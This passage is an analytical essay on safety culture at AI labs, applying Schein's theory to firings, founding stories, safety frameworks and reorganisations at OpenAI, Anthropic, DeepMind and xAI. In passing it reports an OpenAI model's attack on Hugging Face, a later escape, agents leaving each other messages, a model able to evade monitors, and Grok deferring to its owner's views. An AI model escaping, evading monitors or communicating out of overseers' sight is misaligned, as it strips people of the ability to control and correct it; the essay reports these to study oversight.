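The case partly supports OpenAI's position in 2026, because Aschenbrenner told his story publicly and any employee could have learned from it that sharing documents with outsiders was risky. But employees learn less from a dismissal that happened before they arrived. Wang returned to OpenAI only in 2025. If her new colleagues were sending documents to outside researchers every week, she would probably have paid more attention to them than to Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

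Another disputed dismissal became public in February 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". If it was true, OpenAI may have been right to act, and her opposition to the product may have been irrelevant. Her colleagues would have had trouble judging whether it was true, since they could see her position on erotica but not the evidence about her conduct.

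### The board that fired Altman

The most famous dismissal at OpenAI was the board's removal of Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples, even when employees and investors asked for them. As Schein's theory would predict, the staff looked for their own explanations. Some suspected a disagreement over safety and others a personal feud. Nearly all of them signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

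Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, who had all voted to remove him, left the board. Fortune describes them as the directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Shortly before the vote, Altman had complained to Toner about an academic paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's.

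In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, and Altman rejoined the board.

An employee could reasonably have learned that opposing Altman was dangerous even for his bosses. But the directors lost partly because they handled the removal badly. If they had given the staff two or three clear examples of what Altman had concealed, fewer people might have signed the letter. The episode therefore also shows how much an unexplained dismissal can hurt the people who order it.

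Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what these researchers could publish. His account is more useful than a general complaint about morale because it concerns behavior. But he had begun to worry about the culture before the board crisis, so his account is not evidence that the crisis caused the change.

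### The price of speaking after leaving

Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarizes journalist Kelsey Piper's May 2024 reporting in Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements with some former employees. The agreements barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the ban existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

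Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

A secret ban of this kind can mislead the people who stay. If a respected colleague leaves and says nothing, they may assume the colleague had no complaints. Anthropic had also asked some people to sign agreements not to criticize the company. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of these agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

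### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so his departure can't show what Anthropic would do to a critic who wanted to stay. He had been there only four months and gave up his equity, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). That was an expensive decision, because Anthropic went public two months later. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

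The colleagues who publicly agreed with him included Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. No published report suggests that Anthropic has punished either of them. That is mildly reassuring, though a company can sideline people without outsiders hearing about it.

Their comments were also fairly safe for Anthropic to tolerate, since its own leaders have often warned that AI could be catastrophic. Coxon's accusations against the company itself were harsher. A better test would be an employee who attacked a particular decision, such as launching a model expected to make a lot of money, and then stayed for years and won promotions.

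These cases also don't show that Anthropic tolerates critics and OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information, and nobody has accused Hubinger or Marks of that. And OpenAI isn't known to have punished the hundreds of its employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Did anyone go quiet?

Nearly all the evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed after the October firings comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The three researchers say their former colleagues were afraid. They probably heard this from friends at the company, who may not have been typical, and they wrote only a week after losing their jobs. OpenAI's leaders deny having given anyone a reason to be afraid, but some staff may still have been.

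Evidence of changed behavior is weaker still, because reporters can't easily detect a message that nobody sent. The best clue is a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which current and former AI lab employees published a few weeks after Vox revealed the exit agreements. It asked companies to let their staff criticize them over risks. Four current OpenAI employees signed it, all anonymously. Two years later, hundreds of their colleagues put their names to *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI endorsed.

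This comparison suggests that employees speak more freely when their leaders have approved the criticism. But the two letters differ in other ways. By 2026 many more people were worried about AI, and it is easier to sign a long list than a short one.

OpenAI could learn more by counting the safety concerns that staff raised internally each month before and after the firings. METR and Redwood could measure part of the effect without the company's help by comparing how many OpenAI researchers contacted them in August and in November. A drop might only mean that staff were being more careful with secrets, as OpenAI wanted. But if researchers had also stopped asking about published papers, which contain no secrets, they would probably be avoiding much more than the conduct OpenAI says it punished.

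## What do the labs' founding stories tell staff?

When leaders don't explain an alarming event, employees come up with explanations and repeat the best ones to people who weren't there. OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is already a legend to everyone the company has hired since. Most lab employees also weren't there for the founding, so they know it mainly from what the founders say to recruits, on podcasts and, in OpenAI's case, in testimony to a jury.

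### Why Schein ranked stories low

Schein counted stories as a secondary mechanism because a good story leaves out most of the circumstances, and listeners supply their own. *How Founders/Leaders Create Organizational Cultures* (2010) gives the example of Ken Olsen at Digital Equipment, who liked to recall that he had once made a decision, set off down the road and turned around to find nobody behind him. He told this story to explain why he wanted a long debate before any important decision. A manager who had sat through those debates would have understood him, but a new recruit might have concluded that people at Digital ignored his decisions.

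Listeners sometimes draw the right conclusion from a story. In another story, Olsen looked at IBM's personal computer and said he would fire the engineer who designed "that piece of junk", and he did think it was inelegant. But people drew the wrong conclusion from his remark about computers in the home, and someone who heard both stories couldn't tell which one to trust.

Schein thought stories could make a culture vivid to someone who already understood it, but that inferring a culture from stories alone was dangerous.

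### Seven stories that many companies tell

Employees often offer a story as proof that their company is unlike any other. In 1983, Joanne Martin, Martha Feldman, Mary Jo Hatch and Sim Sitkin reported that many of these stories are nearly identical. They found the same seven types in a wide variety of organizations. Each type answers a question that employees worry about:

- What happens when a senior person breaks a rule?
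- Is the big boss human?
- Can someone at the bottom rise to the top?
- Will I get fired?
- Will the company help me if I have to move?
- How will the boss react to a mistake?
- How will the company deal with obstacles?

Tom Watson Jr.'s remark about the executive whose expensive mistakes had educated him belongs to the sixth type. Watson also appears in a well-known story of the first type. A young security supervisor at IBM refused to let him into a restricted area because he was wearing the wrong badge, and Watson waited while someone fetched the right one. In a similar story from the cosmetics company Revlon, a receptionist told the founder, Charles Revson, that he couldn't take away the sign-in sheet. Revson fired her, telling her to ask who he was when she collected her final paycheck.

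The plots are almost the same, but IBM's employees learned that rules applied to everyone, while Revlon's learned that Revson was exempt. Martin and colleagues thought such stories spread because every organization has the same tensions, such as that between treating people as equals and having a boss. A common story can therefore still contain useful information about one company, if listeners pay attention to how it ends.

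### How much comes from the founder?

In *Founders and the Elusiveness of a Cultural Legacy*, Martin, Sitkin and Boehm (1985) tested the idea that a founder creates a company's shared meanings. They compared how the founder and employees of a young Silicon Valley company understood its history. Employees shared some of the founder's interpretations, but groups within the company differed over others. Some of the shared interpretations could also have come from working at a company of that age in that industry, whoever had founded it. The founder had some influence, but much less than the usual accounts of heroic founders suggest.

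One company isn't enough to settle the question. Martin's later book, *Organizational Culture: Mapping the Terrain* (2002), gives an example of how people can come to agree without learning from a founder. It describes an internet start-up that made scheduling software. At first, hardly anything was settled. Then investors seemed likely to refuse a second round of funding, and most of the staff worked nights and weekends to finish the product. They worked together even though marketing staff wanted more help buttons on the website and engineers thought the buttons ruined elegant software. Once the money seemed safe, the staff separated into clearer groups, and technicians and clerical workers felt distant from the top executives. The deadline explains the period of unity at least as well as a founder's influence would, though a founder could easily have taken credit for it.

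Newer research gives founders more weight. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, found that lasting differences between companies account for over 80% of the variation in corporate culture. It traced a company's initial culture partly to its founders' cultural heritage, the racial diversity of their birthplaces, and whether they had lived through a recession early in their careers. These results fit the Stanford research on founders' early employment choices. But founders don't choose their birthplaces to teach staff anything, so they can shape a company deeply even if nobody believes the stories they tell about it.

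### OpenAI and the fear of Google

As OpenAI's founders tell it, Google was well ahead in AI in 2015 after buying DeepMind, and it was dangerous for one company to control such a powerful technology. So they started a nonprofit that would work for everyone and publish much of its research.

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit broadly confirm the worry about Google and show that the founders were thinking about a race before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money than donors would give. They discussed a for-profit company but disagreed over who would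 control it, and Musk left the board in early 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

An employee could cite this history to argue for sharing research, or for refusing to let a few executives decide how to use the technology. Another could cite it to argue for raising as much money as possible, since a nonprofit hopelessly behind Google could not act as a counterweight to it. When Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini in 2025, he was acting on a fear of Google that dates from OpenAI's founding.

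### The founders in court

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he summed up his case as "it's not OK to steal a charity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). He wanted Altman removed from the board and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm.

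OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said that Musk knew about the plans, sued because he couldn't have sole control, and wanted to help his own company, xAI. Altman testified that they had started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Both men presented themselves as defenders of the original mission.

Each side had documents that helped its case. OpenAI had emails from 2017 in which Musk discussed a for-profit structure and sought control of it. Musk had private notes from that November in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him, and that a commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if they converted three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. Private notes can record a passing doubt, but Brockman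 wasn't writing them to impress recruits, so they are better evidence of what he thought than a speech would be. He also disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

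Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission. OpenAI won the case, but its employees didn't get an official version of the company's history. They could, however, read what the founders had told each other in private. An employee who had joined because of the nonprofit story could now see that the founders had doubts about the nonprofit within two years.

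### The group that left OpenAI

Anthropic's story begins in late 2020, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough. They founded Anthropic the next year, aiming to take safety more seriously.

Dario Amodei gave a more complicated account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He said the group had not left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling AI, and that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said they left to pursue their own vision with people they trusted, because arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. Safety was a large part of that vision. But people who leave over trust might build the same kind of company under different leaders, which people who leave over the technology's dangers might not do.

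Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, argue that founders tend to carry over parts of their former company's culture, to varying degrees. Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's largest models and continued to believe that models would keep improving as they grew and were trained on more data. Because Anthropic's founding story is about a break with OpenAI, people can easily overlook what the founders took with them.

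The best evidence for the safety version is Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release the first version of Claude, which it had trained that spring, and to use it for safety research instead. Amodei later told TIME that he had worried about setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a huge audience. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

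This was probably a real sacrifice, because Anthropic's leaders chose not to sell a product that might have made them famous. Nobody knows how large the sacrifice was. The company was about a year old, with little computing power and no experience serving customers, so an early launch might have gone badly. Its leaders also couldn't have known how popular a chatbot would be.

Employees can learn from the decision that Anthropic gives up an advantage when using it would make AI more dangerous, or they can learn that holding back achieved very little, since the race began a few months later with another company leading. Anthropic's conduct since then fits the second lesson at least as well. In a fundraising document that leaked in April 2023, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024, it released Claude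 3 Opus and announced that the model beat rivals on most standard tests, although the reason it had given for waiting in 2022 would have counted against that launch too.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In the version that staff and admirers tell, the founders wanted Google's computing power but insisted that Google set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

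Google never published a list of the board's members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met once, in 2015 at SpaceX, and Musk attended. He helped found OpenAI a few months later. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind does have a council that reviews its projects, but the lab's own executives run it.

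The story encourages safety-minded people to join a powerful company and bargain from within. They could also learn from it to get the terms in writing and check on them later. Some staff still remembered the military condition a decade later, and it was part of the background to the letter that nearly 200 of them signed in 2024. They were using a founding story against their own management, much as OpenAI's critics do. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which showed that the story gave staff little power to enforce the terms.

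### xAI and the truth

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had been arguing that other companies were training AI to lie for the sake of political correctness. He thought an AI that cared most about truth would be safer because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

Musk had set up xAI that March, the same month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, which legally commits a company to a social purpose as well as profit. CNBC later reported that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

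Grok's record on truth is mixed at best. In February 2025, users discovered that it had been instructed to ignore sources critical of Musk. In July, they noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up his opinions on X before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker, and changed Grok's instructions.

An engineer who took the story literally would have objected to both. But if "truth" means whatever other labs are too timid to say, the story mostly supports removing restrictions, and a colleague who wants to add one looks like a censor. The former employee described this second reading when they told The Verge that Musk saw safety as censorship.

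### "Safer if we get there first"

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each gave much the same reason for starting another AI company: powerful AI was coming anyway, the people ahead couldn't be trusted with it, and a more responsible group had to be near the front. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Anthropic's and xAI's were worried about OpenAI. The labs can't all be the most responsible, yet each uses this shared plot to explain why it is different. That makes the story a good example of the same paradox, though it isn't one of the seven types from 1983.

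| Lab | What a cautious employee could take from its story | What a competitive employee could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nobody should control AI alone, so share it and cooperate | Google mustn't win, so raise more money and move faster |
| Anthropic | The founders gave up a launch in 2022, so be ready to do it again | Waiting let OpenAI set the pace, so stay in front |
| Google DeepMind | The founders set conditions before selling, so hold Google to them | The founders sold to get more computing power, so use it to win |
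| xAI | Truth comes first, so don't release a model that misleads people | Only xAI will build an honest AI, so catch up quickly |

The argument for getting there first could be correct, since a careful company might do more good by competing than by staying out and letting a reckless one lead. But the argument is very hard to disprove from inside a lab, because employees have to hurry whether a rival is ahead or behind. Geiger and Antonacopoulou, in *Narratives and Organizational Dynamics*, describe how an organization's stories can reinforce one another and suppress dissenting voices. Somebody who asks whether the lab should be racing at all may then seem to be questioning why everyone else came to work there.

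The cautious and competitive readings lead to different decisions at one point, when a lab is ahead. A lab with a six-month lead can spend four of those months on testing and still finish first. If its leaders wanted the lead for safety, they should be willing to give some of it up. OpenAI's charter comes closest to specifying when a lab would do so. It includes a promise to stop competing with a careful project that is nearer to the goal, but this covers only cases where OpenAI is behind. Researchers usually have a fair idea of how far ahead their lab is, and they can see whether their leaders give up any of that lead.

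## Do team structures, written rules and rituals support leaders' signals?

Leaders can't fully control the stories people tell about a lab, but they have much more control over Schein's other secondary mechanisms: structure, procedures, rituals, physical space and formal statements. The examples below would support or contradict leaders who say that safety comes first. All are hypothetical except the party invitations, which are from the launch of GPT-4o.

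| Mechanism | Supporting case | Contradicting case |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The head of safety can take a disagreement straight to the chief executive | The head of safety reports to someone whose bonus depends on the launch |
| Procedures | A failed test holds up a release until someone fixes the problem | Staff fill in the safety paperwork after the launch |
| Rituals | Leaders publicly thank an engineer who stopped a training run over a false alarm | Invitations to the launch party go out before testing begins |
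| Physical space | Safety staff can enter the rooms where engineers build the next model | Only the people building the model have the right badge |
| Formal statements | Leaders cite the charter when they turn down a profitable deal | Leaders rewrite a rule the week before it would stop them |

A safety framework becomes a formal statement when a lab publishes it, but it is a procedure only if staff follow it, so a published framework can impress outsiders without changing how anyone works.

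### OpenAI moves safety under research

In early July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

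Chen wrote that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He told WIRED that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

This is a reasonable argument. A separate safety team may not see a model until it is nearly finished, when fixing a problem means a delay. A safety researcher who works beside the people training the model can object while the model is still easy to change. Glaese also came from alignment, so the company gave more authority to someone who knew the subject.

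The drawback is a longer route to the top. If Jain thinks a launch should wait, she has to persuade Glaese, who reports to Chen, and Chen is responsible for producing the models. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical commentary, highlights Chen's remark about shorter release cycles. He cited them as a reason to reorganize the safety teams, though those teams might have preferred longer cycles.

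According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the reorganization was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Long-serving employees had heard a similar case for integration when the company absorbed the Superalignment team in 2024, and could compare what was promised then with what followed.

The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence on both sides. It began the day after WIRED published its article, so OpenAI missed the three early warnings while it still had a separate head of safety. His department may not have been responsible for those tests, but even with his independent role, the warnings did not reach someone who would act on them. The company reacted far more strongly to the September escape, after the merger, but the public scandal in between probably explains more of that than the new reporting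 line does.

OpenAI could test whether integration has worked or has weakened safety staff by tracking the objections they raise. If it has worked, they should raise more problems early in training and fewer just before a launch. If it has weakened them, they should raise fewer at every stage, or their objections should go no further than Glaese and Chen.

So many people left at once that staff may have struggled to judge the new structure on its merits. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and run the internal group that advises leaders on whether models are safe to release. One source told Axios that the wider executive departures were an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Even if that was true of some of them, the remaining safety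 staff lost several experienced advocates in about a month.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in its first safety framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff elsewhere, with biology and hacking assigned to different people. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* links the news to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing that could value the company at $1 trillion.

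OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its first version of the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

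In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin's original article said that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI in effect replies that Jain has it, though she also runs the rest of safety.

This matters because dangers can combine. One specialist might accept a model's hacking skill because monitors would catch any misuse, while another might accept its ability to evade monitors because it has shown little tendency to cause harm. Someone has to consider the two judgments together. If the former Preparedness staff still do that, OpenAI's denial is fair, whatever the organization chart looks like.

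Employees would know whether they do. They would also know that OpenAI hired Scandinaro only that year, after Altman publicly advertised the job, and that the company's denial named no successor. A prominent job becoming vacant within months of being filled probably affects their view of safety careers more than the team's name does.

### The same structure at other labs

OpenAI's new arrangement is less unusual than its critics imply. Anthropic also placed Jan Leike's alignment work under its head of research, Jared Kaplan, but kept some of its testing separate. In 2025, its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, was part of the policy department under co-founder Jack Clark.

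Google made much the same move as OpenAI two years earlier, in April 2024, when Sundar Pichai transferred its Responsible AI teams from its general research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Google DeepMind also has councils, separate from any one team, that review its work. One of them, led by co-founder Shane Legg, covers the safety of artificial general intelligence.

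If three labs put safety researchers close to model builders, the reporting line can't explain much of the difference in how those labs treat them. This fits Schein's view that employees can usually interpret a structure in more than one way. An alignment researcher at Anthropic may be content to work under Kaplan because he has backed her team before, while her counterpart at OpenAI may be wary of a similar arrangement because the company disbanded its Superalignment team.

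### How a framework could bind the people who wrote it

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the labs' frameworks tend to include conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and rules for updating the policy. In principle, leaders set the halting conditions before anyone knows which model will meet them, so that they can't choose more convenient ones later.

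In practice, the same leaders usually decide whether the threshold applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets them overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the senior employees who advise on a model's risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards.

Leaders can therefore avoid a delay without breaking any rule by concluding that the model hasn't reached the threshold, judging that its safeguards are good enough, or amending the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from 2026, limits this freedom a little. Whenever the company accepts a risk, it has to write down its reasoning and which foreseeable events would make that reasoning invalid. An employee could later point out that one of those events had happened.

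California law now gives some of these documents more force. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine large developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own published frameworks, and developers must publish their reasons for any important change within 30 days. A fine of that size would have little effect on OpenAI, but a public finding that it broke its own rules might concern it more.

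But OpenAI has two frameworks, and it chose the newer one as its framework under the California law. It wrote that framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework may go further. So the company's leaders could probably break a stricter rule in the older framework without breaking the law.

### What staff learn from a rewrite

All three labs have revised their frameworks, and each has moved in more than one direction. OpenAI's 2025 revision drew attention mostly for a clause about competitors, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

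| Revision | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff must report separately on whether safeguards work | Leaders may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards; OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The framework covers manipulation and models that might resist shutdown, and calls for reviews before some large internal uses | No major promise went, but an earlier version already made adoption partly dependent on what other companies did |
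| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance |

Anthropic's change was the largest. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This could be a more honest policy, since employees may lose respect for a promise they don't expect their leaders to keep. But someone who joined because of the old promise would have learned that Anthropic kept it only until it put the company at a disadvantage.

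OpenAI said it would use its clause about competitors only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment, and that it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are useful, but if every lab may relax its rules when another does, the least careful lab has a lot of influence over everyone's safeguards.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but harmful manipulation is one of the risks in its 2026 governance document. Because OpenAI wrote that document partly to meet European rules, employees who work on manipulation may welcome its inclusion without concluding that their leaders have changed their minds.

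The timing of a revision also affects how staff interpret it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under tighter security, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. The company may have decided that the original standard was unrealistic, but its security staff could have concluded that the company relaxes standards when they conflict with launch dates.

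OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework at a similarly awkward moment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it did so after Astra came close to the highest threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an admission that the old rules were out of date. They probably were, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, long before any launch. OpenAI then judged Astra under the existing framework and accepted the stricter requirements of the "critical" label, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise about the next version would have been.

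### Committees and reporting channels

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, which made the committee more independent of the person whose decisions it was supposed to check. Since the company's restructuring in 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

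Confidentiality may help the committee speak frankly with executives, but it also keeps employees from learning from its decisions. If Kolter's committee has blocked three launches and nobody below the executives knows, the average engineer has no more reason to respect it than if it had blocked none.

People can also bypass a committee. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 that used the then-unreleased GPT-4, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed it.

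Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They evidently thought these groups had enough authority to be worth writing to. If any of these groups replied, it apparently did so in private.

California requires large developers to let certain safety employees report serious dangers anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and pass reports to its directors each quarter. Since 2024, Anthropic's framework has included a similar channel for reporting breaches of the framework. Reports go to the responsible scaling officer, but staff can take a complaint about that officer to the board. This exception matters because Kaplan held that post while also running research.

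The monthly update may matter more than the anonymity. An employee who hears nothing for half a year will probably assume nobody read her report and tell colleagues so. Employees also need to know what their company has promised before they can report a breach. One former OpenAI employee said in 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

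### Effigies and locked rooms

Ilya Sutskever led rituals at OpenAI while he was chief scientist. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that he led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party, and that he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human values at an off-site meeting for leaders. The burning was meant to symbolize the company's commitment to its founding principles. Its message must have been clear to those who saw it, but the team Sutskever set up to align AI with human values no longer existed by May 2024.

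Physical space at the labs mostly reflects a fear of theft. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and restricted sensitive projects to small groups. Employees working on one model had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in a shared office. Meta reportedly seated its most sought-after new researchers near Mark Zuckerberg, in an area that other staff needed special permission to enter.

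Both arrangements show employees which work is valued. They can also make it harder for a safety researcher to hear about a worrying result over lunch. A lab can avoid this by including safety staff in each secret project from the start. Otherwise, the people most likely to object may learn about a model only when its builders think it is ready.

### When rules and conduct disagree

Schein claims that team structures, written rules and rituals fail when they conflict with leaders' conduct. This is hard to test when they agree with that conduct, so cases of conflict are more useful. Astra's delay, for example, followed both OpenAI's framework and its leaders' decisions, so it can't show which of them mattered to staff.

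Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, although it had promised governments that it would be open about its safety testing. Google explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. If its leaders accepted that explanation, the staff who prepare model cards had reason to think that launches took priority over safety reporting.

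Anthropic's recent history also fits the theory, though in this case the leaders showed more restraint than the company's new framework would have led people to expect. Two months after loosening that framework, they kept Mythos from the public.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A company may not need a permanent team to explain its mission. But if employees were unsure whether the mission still guided decisions, the team could do little to convince them, because it didn't have the power to make those decisions.

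Schein's claim is about what employees come to believe, but a rule can restrain a company without changing anyone's beliefs. An engineer who thinks a safety review is pointless still can't release a model if the system requires a signature she doesn't have, and an executive may follow a framework only because California could fine the company. Automatic checks like these are worth having, particularly if leaders lose interest in safety. They work less well in situations nobody foresaw, as when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents leaving each other messages.

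David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarizes his argument that releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable. The company replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson is one critic who had already decided to leave, but he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and knew its written safety record unusually well. He objected to how OpenAI develops and releases models, which a more thorough report would not change.
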